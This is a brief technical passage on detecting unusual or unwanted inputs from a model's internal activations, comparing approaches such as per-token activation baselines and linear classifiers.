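Measuring how later layers respond to an activation may work better, but so far the evidence comes from synthetic vectors, not unusual texts. An improvement that takes less compute is to compare each token's activation with the average for the same token instead of the average for all tokens. This removes the variation that only reflects which words the text contains. If examples of the unwanted inputs are available, one can also train a linear classifier on them.
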